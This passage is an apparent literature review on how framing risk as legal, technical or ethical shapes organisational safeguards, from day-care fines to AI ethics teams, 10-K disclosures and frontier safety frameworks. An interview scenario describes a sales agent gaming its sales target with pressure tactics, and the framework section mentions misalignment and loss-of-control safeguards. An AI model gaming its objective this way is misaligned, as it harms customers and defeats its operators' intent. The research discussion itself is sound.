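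It is less clear why labels have this effect. *Social Framing Effects* (Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) reports more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in an otherwise identical "Stock Market Game". But the difference vanished when the players moved one after the other or when only one of them had a choice. If the label had changed what players wanted, it should have had an effect in those versions too, so it seems to have changed what they expected of each other. An engineer deciding alone whether to report a defect does not have to guess what a partner will do at the same moment, so these results may not apply to her.

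Students may also be poor stand-ins for managers. Wit and Wilke (1990) asked 124 undergraduates and 239 managers to choose between storing chemical waste, which paid better in the short term, and treating it, which was better for the community. Whether a reward for treating the waste came from the government or the parent company made no difference among the students. Among the managers, rewards from the parent company were highly effective, but rewards from the government were counterproductive.

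### Fines at day-care centres

The most famous evidence that a fine can backfire comes from a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

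At the centres that introduced the fine, late collections rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. These centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents continued to arrive late as often as they had under the fine. A regulator that tries a weak penalty may therefore be unable to restore the earlier level of compliance by removing it.

As the paper's title suggests, Gneezy and Rustichini thought that parents had come to treat the fine as a price. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher's goodwill, and afterwards she was buying extra childcare cheaply. But they also offered an explanation that doesn't involve morality. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They would have learned from the small fine that the consequences were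 mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals but did not measure how parents saw their lateness, so their data do not show which explanation is right. The sample was also small, with ten centres in one city. The strong sanctions in the pollution experiment suggest that a much larger fine might well have made parents arrive on time.

### When victims and witnesses can act

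Most of these studies examine only the person tempted to do wrong, but Chui and Grieder also included a victim and a witness. They recruited 384 students at a Swiss university to play a game in groups of three for real money. Each player started with 100 points. One player could take 60 points from another, but kept only 40 of them. The victim could pay to report the theft. The witness received a hint about what had happened, which was 80 per cent reliable, and could pay to support the report. That support triggered an investigation with a 55, 85 or 100 per cent chance of reaching the right answer.

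| Behaviour (per cent) | No system | Weak (55%) | Strong (85%) | Very strong (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stole when they could | 52.5 | 68.8 | 50.9 | 36.8 |
| Reported a theft | 93.5 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Supported a report that matched the hint | 70.3 | 55.1 | 61.5 | 75.0 |

The weak system was worse than no system on every measure. This looks like a replication of Tenbrunsel and Messick's result, but the game's rules could explain it more simply. Without a system, a witness who supported a report punished the accused directly and with certainty, leaving a thief with 40 points. Under the weak system, the same thief had a 45 per cent chance of escaping with 130 points, for an average of about 80. A purely selfish player therefore had more reason to steal under the weak system. However, having no system produced the most false accusations.

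A follow-up with 360 students compared only the weak and very strong systems. Again the very strong system halved stealing, from 70.2 to 35.5 per cent. Chui and Grieder also asked participants what they thought of stealing, before they played and after ten rounds. From the start, people under the very strong system judged stealing to be slightly more unethical and less typical, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the end, the difference in how typical stealing seemed had grown to a full standard deviation, while the difference in moral judgement had barely grown.

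These results challenge the view that sanctions replace moral thinking with calculation, since a strong system apparently encouraged both. They do not refute it, because the follow-up had no group without a system. Both systems may have weakened moral judgement, with the strong one weakening it less. By the last round, the very strong system also seemed to reduce theft mainly by making theft look unusual, and only weakly, if at all, by making it look wrong.

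### Compliance and business

Experiments on business frames can't show what a compliance framing does, because the two framings can lead to different decisions. Someone who sees a decision as business asks whether breaking a rule would be profitable, while someone who sees it as compliance asks what the rule requires and whether the organisation can prove it obeyed. A compliance officer may refuse a profitable breach, and some people obey the law because they think they ought to.

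*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016), a doctoral dissertation on American financial regulation, studied how fines and admissions of fault affect managers' compliance. The Securities and Exchange Commission usually lets companies settle a case without admitting fault, and critics say this turns penalties into a cost of business. Sooy recruited 480 people online, about two-thirds of whom had supervised others. They played either a plant manager who could save money by switching off pollution controls or a financial manager who could hide bad news before a share offering. Sooy varied the strength of the fine, whether it fell on the manager or the firm, and whether a settlement required an admission of fault.

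Participants could break the rule, meet its minimum requirements, or eliminate the harm at extra cost to themselves. These options distinguish grudging obedience from real effort, which matters for theories of symbolic compliance. When penalties fell on managers personally, the prospect of admitting fault made them more likely to see the decision as an ethical one, to comply, and to do more than the minimum. When penalties fell on the firm, adding an admission of fault made no further difference.

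Participants who expected heavy financial costs complied more often but were less likely to go beyond the minimum. Those who expected social consequences, such as a damaged reputation, complied more often and also went beyond the minimum. Sooy did not assign these expectations at random, so these patterns may partly reflect other differences between the participants. Another group faced settlements that would stay private. An admission of fault still made these participants more likely to see an ethical choice, but they did not comply more than others, so recognising a moral problem was apparently not enough to increase compliance when nobody else would find out.

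Company rules also have mixed effects. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, gave 374 people a story about a manager who receives a gift from a company bidding for a contract. The code of conduct either clearly told staff to return gifts or was vague. The punishment was either a warning and training or possible dismissal, and colleagues either returned all gifts or accepted them. Colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect, both on whether people expected the manager to keep the gift and on whether they would keep it themselves. Where colleagues accepted gifts, a clear code reduced people's intention to keep the gift only if serious punishment backed it. Punishment without a clear rule could make matters worse.

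This is a modest argument for the compliance framing, since rules and penalties helped most where the workplace culture was bad. A cartel experiment by Boulu-Reshef (2023) provides a stronger one. Participants could join an agreement that raised their own earnings and reduced a third person's. Sanctions based on compliance or exclusion deterred them far more than fines or leniency did. The moral cost of hurting the third person had a statistically significant but limited effect, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace rules with appeals to conscience.

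Punishing one kind of bad behaviour can also increase another. In a simulation by Bell and colleagues (1989), which the National Academies review describes, players drew points from a shared pool and could steal from each other. Players who were more likely to be punished for draining the pool did so less but stole more, and punishing theft led players to take more from the pool. Michael Power's theory of auditing predicts this kind of shift, although ordinary self-interest is enough to explain it here.

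### Software developers and AI buyers

Few of these experiments have involved technology workers. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is an exception. It tested 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with eleven short stories about ethical problems at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, which had just updated the code for the first time since 1992. The researchers' university, NC State (2018), reported no significant difference between these participants' answers and those of a control group.

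The result counts against the idea that a company can improve decisions just by showing its staff a code. But it is weaker evidence about framing than it appears, because the stories already presented ethical problems and the control group may have been thinking about ethics too. In ordinary work, a choice about data or defaults often looks purely technical. A code might help there, or developers might never think to consult it. With 168 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect, and the situations were imaginary, so participants' answers had no consequences for their deadlines or promotions.

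Participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do it themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. This hints that concrete cases might work better than principles, but the sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already have cared more about ethics.

Many institutions buy AI from suppliers, which creates another way to overlook harm. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment about a company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company had raised the price to $9. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. The first group judged the original company more harshly, even though patients paid less in their version. But people who read both versions thought that selling the rights was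 worse. An employer that buys hiring software may be judged just as leniently for harm its supplier causes. Comparing the purchase with building the same tool in-house might make that harm easier to see.

None of these experiments varies whether people who build or buy AI see its risk as legal, technical or ethical. Researchers could test this by showing three groups of managers the supermarket chain's ranking tool and its problem with employment gaps, describing the problem to one group as a possible breach of discrimination law, to another as a possible malfunction and to the third as a possible injustice. They could record which safeguards the managers asked for, how much they would spend, and whether anyone cancelled the project. Without such a comparison, the experimental case that framing shapes AI safeguards rests on analogy with experiments on pollution, gifts and games.

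### Objections to accurate weapons

Survey experiments on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, come closer to separating ethical objections from concerns about reliability. Evidence that such a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier should reassure people who object only because it might hit the wrong person, but it should make little difference to those who believe a machine should never decide to kill.

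In *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2022) described to participants a fictional military strike that killed civilians, varying the weapon's autonomy. As autonomy increased, participants approved of the strike less and considered it less ethical, but autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators. This looks like a moral objection to the machine itself, but participants may have assumed that a more autonomous weapon is generally more likely to go wrong.

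The same researchers examined that possibility in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. They considered worries about accidents, who would be responsible for them, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed autonomous weapons were compared with human-controlled ones. There was only limited evidence that people concerned about human dignity were more opposed. For much of the American public, then, the objection seems to be largely about reliability, and better technology could weaken it.

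That finding is about what people think and does not show that the argument from dignity is wrong. Researchers can tell respondents that a weapon is more accurate, but an army would have to prove it under conditions that its tests may not have covered. Diplomats, some of whom defend human control on principle, may respond differently from the public.

National interest can also sway opinion. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American forces, and more supportive of developing them when they feared that other countries or armed groups would do so first.

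## Interviews and surveys inside organisations

Interviewers have asked people who build AI to explain how they would handle its risks, which none of these experiments did. An interview can reveal reasons that a choice on a form doesn't. But people may describe better reasoning to an interviewer than they use at work.

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. They wanted to build on a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), which had asked AI practitioners, crowdworkers and members of the US public to choose between values. One question asked whether the developers of a film-streaming service should put performance or privacy first, if collecting more sensitive data could improve its recommendations. Practitioners were more likely to favour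 fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the public emphasised safety, privacy and performance. The answers did not show why people chose as they did.

### Ten decisions about AI agents

Roberts and Zarrin's interviews each lasted 30 minutes and covered three stories about business software, divided into ten parts. Most new parts added a complication, and the interviewer asked whether it changed the participant's answer.

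In the first story, a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible, then complains that the agent has found a way to "beat" the system and that every seller is earning the maximum bonus. The agent pressures people to decide quickly and disparages competitors. This is legal, but complaints rise sharply and customers leave. A colleague points out that successful human sellers use much the same tactics, and suggests a dial that lets each customer choose how aggressive the agent should be. Participants had to say where, if anywhere, the maker should set a limit, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a person.

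The second story resembles the supermarket chain's problem. An agent that assigns jobs to field workers gives some of them more work than others, and correcting this would make the schedule less efficient. Customers start using its recommendations to decide on bonuses, promotions and performance ratings that can lead to people losing their jobs. The data then show that it favours men, younger workers and people without children. Finally, some of the affected workers go to the press, although the agent has passed every required review. This last part is a good test of a compliance framing because the harm continues despite the reviews.

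In the third story, a purchasing agent begins to count the cost of suppliers' emissions, and a customer who doesn't know this complains about delays and higher costs. Participants first advised on the complaint. They then imagined being an executive who could make the new measure compulsory, on by default or off by default, and finally gave their opinion as ordinary citizens.

Roberts and Zarrin had expected to sort the answers by the twelve values in the earlier survey. Most participants very rarely reasoned in terms of those values, and many talked about legal standards, company policy or business practice. The researchers therefore regrouped the answers by the kind of argument people made into three styles, which they called customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric.

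Customer-centric participants saw the agent as a neutral tool. They thought its maker should supply a trustworthy, lawful product and leave decisions about its use to the customer. One software engineer, referring to Microsoft's note-taking program, asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Design-centric participants wanted controls inside the product. An engineering manager thought the agent should be able to detect that its own strategy was bad, and another software engineer wanted a human to make every final decision.

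Ethics-centric participants thought AI makers had duties that neither the law nor customers imposed on them. A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." An applied scientist wanted to hold AI to a higher standard than people, and thought a correlation with gender, age or parental status was enough to show a system was unfair.

These styles only partly match the compliance, reliability and ethical framings. Design-centric reasoning resembles the reliability framing, but it also includes following the company's policy on responsible AI. Legality falls mostly under the customer-centric style, along with revenue and the customer's freedom to choose. A pure compliance framing hardly appears, perhaps because Roberts and Zarrin wrote the stories to require no legal knowledge. That is a strange choice for a story about software that favours men, since such software raises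 obvious questions about discrimination law.

Most participants had a dominant style. One product manager reasoned ethically in eight of the ten parts. Another usually put customers first, and made an openly ethical argument about holding the agent to a higher standard only because it suited the company's long-term interests. Some of this consistency could be chance. A person who picked one of the three styles at random for each part would use their most frequent style in about five of the ten, and a group of eleven such people would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of including someone who reached eight. The parts also belonged to continuing stories, so a participant who had condemned the sales agent in one part would naturally build on that answer in the next.

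The coding is also open to doubt because Roberts seems to have done it alone, and a coder who has already labelled a participant "ethics-centric" may read that participant's next answer the same way. In their discussion, Roberts and Zarrin call one engineering manager consistently customer-focused, but they also use the manager's answers as leading examples of the design-centric style. They admit that some answers could fit several styles and recommend that future studies compare the judgements of more than one coder.

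They also noticed that technical staff often leaned towards design-centric reasoning, which would make sense if people's jobs shaped how they saw problems. But three of the product managers each had a different dominant style, and with 11 participants any pattern by job is a guess. Zarrin directs a Microsoft research hub, which may have influenced who took part and how frankly they spoke.

More fundamentally, the study can't show whether a person's style affects the safeguards they choose. Wanting technical safeguards is part of the definition of the design-centric style, so design-centric participants were bound to recommend them. Roberts and Zarrin advise companies to mix the styles within a team, because most participants used only one or two and probably had blind spots. This advice fits the theory of rigid framing, but they didn't test whether people notice harms they had missed when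 asked to reconsider a story from another style's point of view.

### Persuading product teams

A person's style of reasoning matters less if somebody else makes the decision, as was usually the case for the 26 AI ethics workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Their study builds on research by Ali and colleagues (2023), who called such workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to change their companies from within. Ali and colleagues found that companies' ethical principles and procedures were often disconnected from what happened to their products.

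The workers in the later study had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring rarely disrupts anyone's plans, whereas a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. One team got a fairness measure into its company's system for testing product changes, but then faced a separate struggle to get colleagues to act on the results. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch was told from the start that the findings would not change the launch date. Another ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature because it thought the feature would help sell the product, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise.

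Legal arguments worked best. According to one participant, a single lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any number of unhappy executives. In response to existing or expected laws, some companies had set up whole teams to document their models or to address unfairness in who sees which advertisements. But some participants complained that compliance had left too few resources for explaining AI decisions to users or giving them more control. One felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products.

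Arguments about product quality could work because they matched the product team's own interests. If a language model insults people or invents facts, customers may leave. Such arguments were weak when the harm fell on few people. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because it was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets. Focusing on what users enjoy can itself be harmful. Executives at one social media company wanted to reduce all political and civic content to make the platform more entertaining, and a team responsible for information integrity had to argue that some of it was valuable.

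Companies gave their ethics teams more freedom during a public crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election. Some of the resulting projects continued after the crisis, but many quick fixes were crude. One company introduced a list of forbidden words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. One participant warned that blocking words about identity could remove the groups they describe from a product's output.

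A manager who worked on fairness said these arguments had limits. If there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness seriously harmed the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

These accounts are the best evidence here that framing affects safeguards, because they come from people who had tried several arguments inside the same companies. But a legal argument also comes with the threat of a lawsuit. Ethics workers could not have got the same result by calling something a legal problem if no law applied, so the penalty may have mattered more than the framing. Nobody compared what happened when the same concern was described in two different ways. Ahlawat and colleagues also did not interview legal or policy teams, or the product teams that made the decisions, so they heard only one side. Some product teams apparently resented outsiders telling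 them what was right for their platform.

Formal procedures helped, which counts against the view that they are mostly symbolic. At companies with well-developed programmes, product teams had to pass ethics, privacy and security reviews before release. Because they expected the ethics review, they had to think about possible harms in advance, and senior leaders sometimes challenged the figures in the documents. But the scientist who could not affect the launch date worked at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures. A compulsory review strengthens ethics workers' negotiating position, but the product team can still make the final decision.

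Several participants did not want more authority. They thought their job was to provide accurate information and that product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. This division of work makes sense when choosing between two acceptable designs, but is much less convincing when deciding whether to release the product.

### Why managers pay for safeguards

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, interviewed 34 managers from a range of sectors about why their organisations invest in governing AI. Managers who reasoned from values talked about doing the right thing or living up to the company's identity. Those who reasoned instrumentally talked about making or saving money, which included complying with the law, managing risk and making products more attractive.

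Instrumental reasoning led to targets that companies could measure, and people saw it as effective, but it encouraged short-term thinking and could look insincere. Reasoning from values brought in senior executives and made people accountable, but it often failed to produce a clear plan. Mittelstadt expected a similar problem with ethical principles. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reasoning, so that ethical goals come with concrete measures and financial goals don't displace all the others.

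Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues took the two categories from research on corporate social responsibility. They therefore started with a division that grouped compliance with profit, and a manager who obeys the law out of a sense of duty fits neither category well. Managers may also approve spending for one reason and later justify it with another. A manager who expects a fine might tell an interviewer about the company's values, and one with a moral concern might have learned to talk to the finance department about risk. Two of the five researchers work at IBM, which sells software for governing AI and would benefit if more managers thought such spending worthwhile.

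Money was also the most frequent difficulty in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a Swiss study by Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025). Between June and September 2024 they interviewed nine professionals and two academics, then held a workshop for 13 people. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI, or expected to finish the job in a few weeks. One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks.

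The other difficulties concerned company structure, unclear concepts, workplace culture and regulation. Some interviewees did not know what words such as "transparency" should mean in their daily work, and technical staff struggled to find a way to measure trustworthiness. Another interviewee complained that some people thought they could add a privacy technology and be done, which is a fair criticism of treating AI risk narrowly as a matter of technical reliability. Switzerland had not yet decided whether to adopt its own version of the EU's AI Act, and companies tended to wait and see what others did. Uncertainty about the law gives a company a reason to do nothing if it expects the law to define its responsibilities.

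Several of the Swiss interviewees worked for consultancies or a provider of AI compliance services. They have seen many companies from the inside, but they also earn their living from the difficulties they describe. The study's sample is too small to show how common each difficulty is.

Some managers would divide ethical principles among procedures they already have. Viganò and colleagues describe earlier interviews with ten Finnish software executives, in which managers suggested treating technical robustness as part of risk management and the well-being of society as part of sustainability. This would give each principle a budget and an owner, but nobody would be clearly responsible for asking whether the company should build the product.

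### Who does the work

Companies in Switzerland usually spread responsibility for AI across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little involvement from top management. The supermarket chain's ranking problem could therefore become a legal or a testing question, depending on which team received it.

The American technology companies relied heavily on people with a product or engineering background. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants included ten product or project managers, nine engineers and four researchers. The study sought people close to product development, so these numbers do not represent the whole profession. Still, "AI ethicist" can be a misleading label for somebody who spends most of the week writing measurement software or negotiating release dates. Even at these companies, lawyers advised on priorities and, in some cases, identified the products that needed closer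 review.

Five of the 26 participants were contractors or volunteers, and several lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One participant described a company that had dismissed a senior ethics employee and informally asked the participant to continue part of the work as a volunteer. This insecurity gives ethics workers a strong incentive to choose problems that produce quick, visible results, even if they think other problems are more important.

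### Older surveys of ethics programmes

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how ordinary staff respond to a compliance or ethics programme. Larger surveys from the 1990s can help, although they covered corporate conduct in general rather than AI. The largest, by Treviño et al., went to more than 10,000 randomly chosen employees at all levels of six American companies, according to *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017).

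A news item, *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999), describes the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's survey of more than 2,800 employees at six large American companies. The findings are so similar to those above that this is probably the same survey. If so, fewer than three in ten of the employees contacted replied, and those who distrusted management most may have been among the least willing to reply.

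The survey asked employees what they thought their company's ethics programme was for. It distinguished four aims: encouraging shared values, detecting and punishing violations, maintaining good relations with customers and the community, and protecting top management from blame. The study then compared these perceptions with seven outcomes. Employees reported how often in the past year they had seen each of 32 kinds of misconduct, such as lying to customers or padding expenses, on a scale from "never" to "very frequently". They also rated, among other things, whether colleagues would report a violation, ask for advice or give a manager bad news.

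| What employees thought the programme was for | Link with the outcomes |
|---|---|
| Encouraging shared values | The best results on all seven |
| Detecting and punishing violations | Helpful, but less so |
| Good relations with customers and the community | Helpful, but less so |
| Protecting top management | More misconduct seen, less awareness of ethical issues, less willingness to seek advice |

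Treviño and colleagues think that most real programmes combine compliance and values, and that a programme based mainly on values can be highly effective if the company also disciplines people who break the rules. The finding in *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* about willingness to report misconduct is consistent with this view.

Workplace culture may matter more than the type of programme. *Modeling the Message* (Killingsworth, 2012), an article by a practising lawyer, reports that nine aspects of culture in the 1999 survey, including fair treatment and open discussion of ethical issues, were more strongly linked to good outcomes than the type of programme. Fair treatment was most strongly linked to loyalty to the company and willingness to give managers bad news.

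Later commercial surveys gave conflicting results on whether formal controls are linked to less misconduct. Killingsworth describes one by the accounting firm KPMG in which employees at companies with comprehensive compliance programmes reported less misconduct and were far more confident that their employer would protect a whistleblower. But a survey by the Corporate Executive Board, a business research company, found that differences in compliance controls had no meaningful influence on how much misconduct employees saw, and that fear of retaliation was the strongest predictor of misconduct.

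Surveys that question each person only once can't show that a programme caused any of these outcomes. An employee who sees her manager get away with fraud may conclude that the ethics programme exists to protect managers. Her opinion would then be a result of the misconduct, even if the programme did nothing to cause it.

The survey questions create further problems. The survey measured loyalty by whether employees agreed with the statement "I feel attached to the company because of its values." People who think the company's programme is about values will naturally agree with that more often. Another statement said that staff made better decisions because of the company's ethics or compliance activities, so respondents had to judge cause and effect for themselves. Counting observed misconduct is more concrete, but a good programme may teach people to notice misconduct they used to overlook,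 which would make the company look worse.

All six companies had programmes, so comparing them cannot support the claim in the 1999 news item that a programme seen as protecting top management can lead to more misconduct than having no programme.

Following the same workplace over time is a better method. Laufer and co-authors studied bank employees before and after the bank introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, they still found less observed misconduct, stronger intentions to behave ethically and more confidence that the bank could manage ethical problems. Employees also came to see the bank's stated values as more important, but that gain disappeared after the second year. The order of events makes it more plausible that the training had an effect, though other changes at the bank during those years could have contributed.

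## Company disclosures, safety policies and voluntary limits

An employee risks little by giving an interviewer a flattering account of her company's ethics, but companies have to be more careful in documents that investors, regulators or customers could later use against them. Companies listed on American stock markets must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can bring fines, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges.

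### What companies disclose

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched for words related to AI in more than 30,000 of these filings, which came from over 7,000 companies and covered 2020 to 2024. In that time, the share of companies mentioning AI in the risk section rose from 4 to 43 per cent. By 2024, 26 per cent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while 7 per cent did the reverse.

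The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 of the 2024 filings, because counting words doesn't show what companies are worried about. Ten filings came from the largest technology companies, 20 from a random sample, and 20 from companies that mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without mentioning it as part of their business. Two researchers labelled every sentence separately and agreed at least 82 per cent of the time on each kind of risk.

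Legal risk, such as new regulation or a copyright lawsuit, averaged the most sentences per filing, at 11. Competitive risk, such as falling behind rivals, averaged 8, harm to society 5 and reputational risk 2. These averages look too high, because 444 sentences across 50 filings is fewer than nine per filing. The researchers may have counted some sentences more than once or left out filings that had none, so the order of the categories is more reliable than the numbers. Most of the large technology companies mentioned all four kinds of risk.

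This order suggests a compliance framing combined with ordinary business worries, but it could also arise simply because the law requires companies to disclose risks to themselves and their investors. The supermarket chain could be seriously worried about rejecting parents unfairly and still leave that risk out of its 10-K, unless it expected them to sue.

In their filings, the largest technology companies tended to blame harm to society on others, such as criminals who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and seldom mentioned their own part in building the technology. Some companies were franker, such as a Blackstone infrastructure fund, which admitted that neither its manager nor the companies it invests in could fully validate the accuracy of AI tools. None of the 50 filings mentioned job losses caused by AI or dangerous capabilities such as helping to develop weapons.

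In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used 539 annual reports, AI policies and other documents to record which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model coded the documents first, and people checked every result. Companies received credit for recognising a risk even if they described no response to it.

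Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 did the same. These figures are compatible with the rise in American filings that mention AI risk. A company that warned only about the cost of new AI laws would count as mentioning AI risk in the 10-K study, but here it would probably count as acknowledging none of the risks.

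The risks that the 100 largest companies acknowledged most often were discrimination (41 per cent) and weapons and cyberattacks (35 per cent). Only 18 per cent acknowledged that AI might perform unreliably, and only 4 per cent that it might work less well for some groups than for others, as when software for detecting skin cancer is less accurate on darker skin. Discrimination is a familiar legal category, which may explain why companies mention it ten times as often as unequal accuracy. But many people use the word "bias" for both problems, so the coders may have counted some statements about unequal accuracy as discrimination.

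Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. They found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 companies mentioned the danger that AI could concentrate power among those who control it. The experts were forecasting harm up to 2030, so a company might reasonably disagree. Companies did acknowledge more of the risks that the experts thought their industry was vulnerable to.

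When a company's public documents don't mention a risk, outsiders can't tell from them whether the company is managing it privately or has never thought about it. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 responded. A statement doesn't prove that a company has acted, either. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risk, but companies rarely connected their measures to a particular risk. A company can comply with the 10-K rules by saying nothing about AI (null compliance), because the law requires it to disclose only significant risks. Investors therefore can't tell whether a company that omits AI considers the risk minor or has broken the rules.

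Compulsory disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the UK required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. But emissions are easier to compare than AI risks, because every company can report them in tonnes.

### How a frontier safety framework works

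OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, are missing from the large-company study because neither was listed on a stock market. But both publish a more specialised document called a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one.

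A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability that a future model might have and sets a threshold for it. It then tests new models and promises particular safeguards if one reaches the threshold. For example, Meta's framework included the danger that a model could carry out a complete cyberattack on a well-defended company without human help. One ability that would enable this is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. If a model reached the most serious level, Meta would limit access to a few experts, and it would stop development if it could not reduce the risk enough.

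The companies' safety frameworks mostly treat AI risk as a matter of technical reliability, in which engineers define a limit, measure the model against it and respond if the model exceeds it. But someone first has to decide how much danger is acceptable, which is an ethical question, and the frameworks are especially weak on it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither OpenAI nor any of the other companies states what probability of such harm it would accept.

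### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks.

| What the framework should cover | Median score (%) | Highest score (%) | Best provisions combined (%) |
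|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | 32 (OpenAI) | 47 |
| Setting and justifying limits | 17 | 28 (OpenAI) | 39 |
| Safeguards | 21 | 41 (Anthropic) | 54 |
| Decision-making and oversight | 20 | 49 (Anthropic) | 75 |
| Overall | 18 | 34 (Anthropic) | 54 |

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only what companies had written, so a developer with excellent practices and a short document would score badly. A developer could also get credit for commitments it does not keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised in its framework. The evaluators work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

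Scientific uncertainty can explain some of the gaps. Safeguards against losing control of a model had a median score of 6 per cent, and researchers still don't know which ones would work. But companies can appoint a senior risk officer or involve their internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

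Many of the promises also let companies back out. Companies often write that they "may" take a step, or will do so "as appropriate". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all judged some risks relative to what was already available or what competitors were doing. This makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

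Some thresholds became vaguer over time. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. A later version dropped both the figure and the dates. A draft of xAI's framework from February 2025 set specific limits on performance in cyber tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and it exceeded those limits. The final framework, published in August, omitted them.

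Vaughan's theory of the space shuttle disaster predicts that organisations will loosen their limits after harmless breaches, and the xAI case fits. But xAI may have had other reasons for the change, such as discovering that its tests measured real danger poorly, and outsiders cannot tell without a published explanation.

### Who decides what is acceptable

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes the more basic objection that, under the frameworks, the companies creating the risk decide on society's behalf how much risk is tolerable. Developers choose which risks to cover, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

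Singhal therefore considers the frameworks a form of security. Security means enforcing a boundary that a system's owner has drawn, usually around one part of the system, whereas safety depends on the whole system, including the people who use it. A gun locked in a safe is secure, but a society is safe from guns only if gun owners don't shoot anyone. Similarly, a model might stay within every limit its developer set and still cause harm because a customer connected it to the wrong tools.

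Singhal acknowledges the good reply that the frameworks already consider how people will use a model and what risk remains after the safeguards. Singhal also accepts that starting with a model's capabilities is reasonable and that some safeguards, such as keeping a model away from dangerous tools, can reduce real harm. Singhal leaves open how well the frameworks work.

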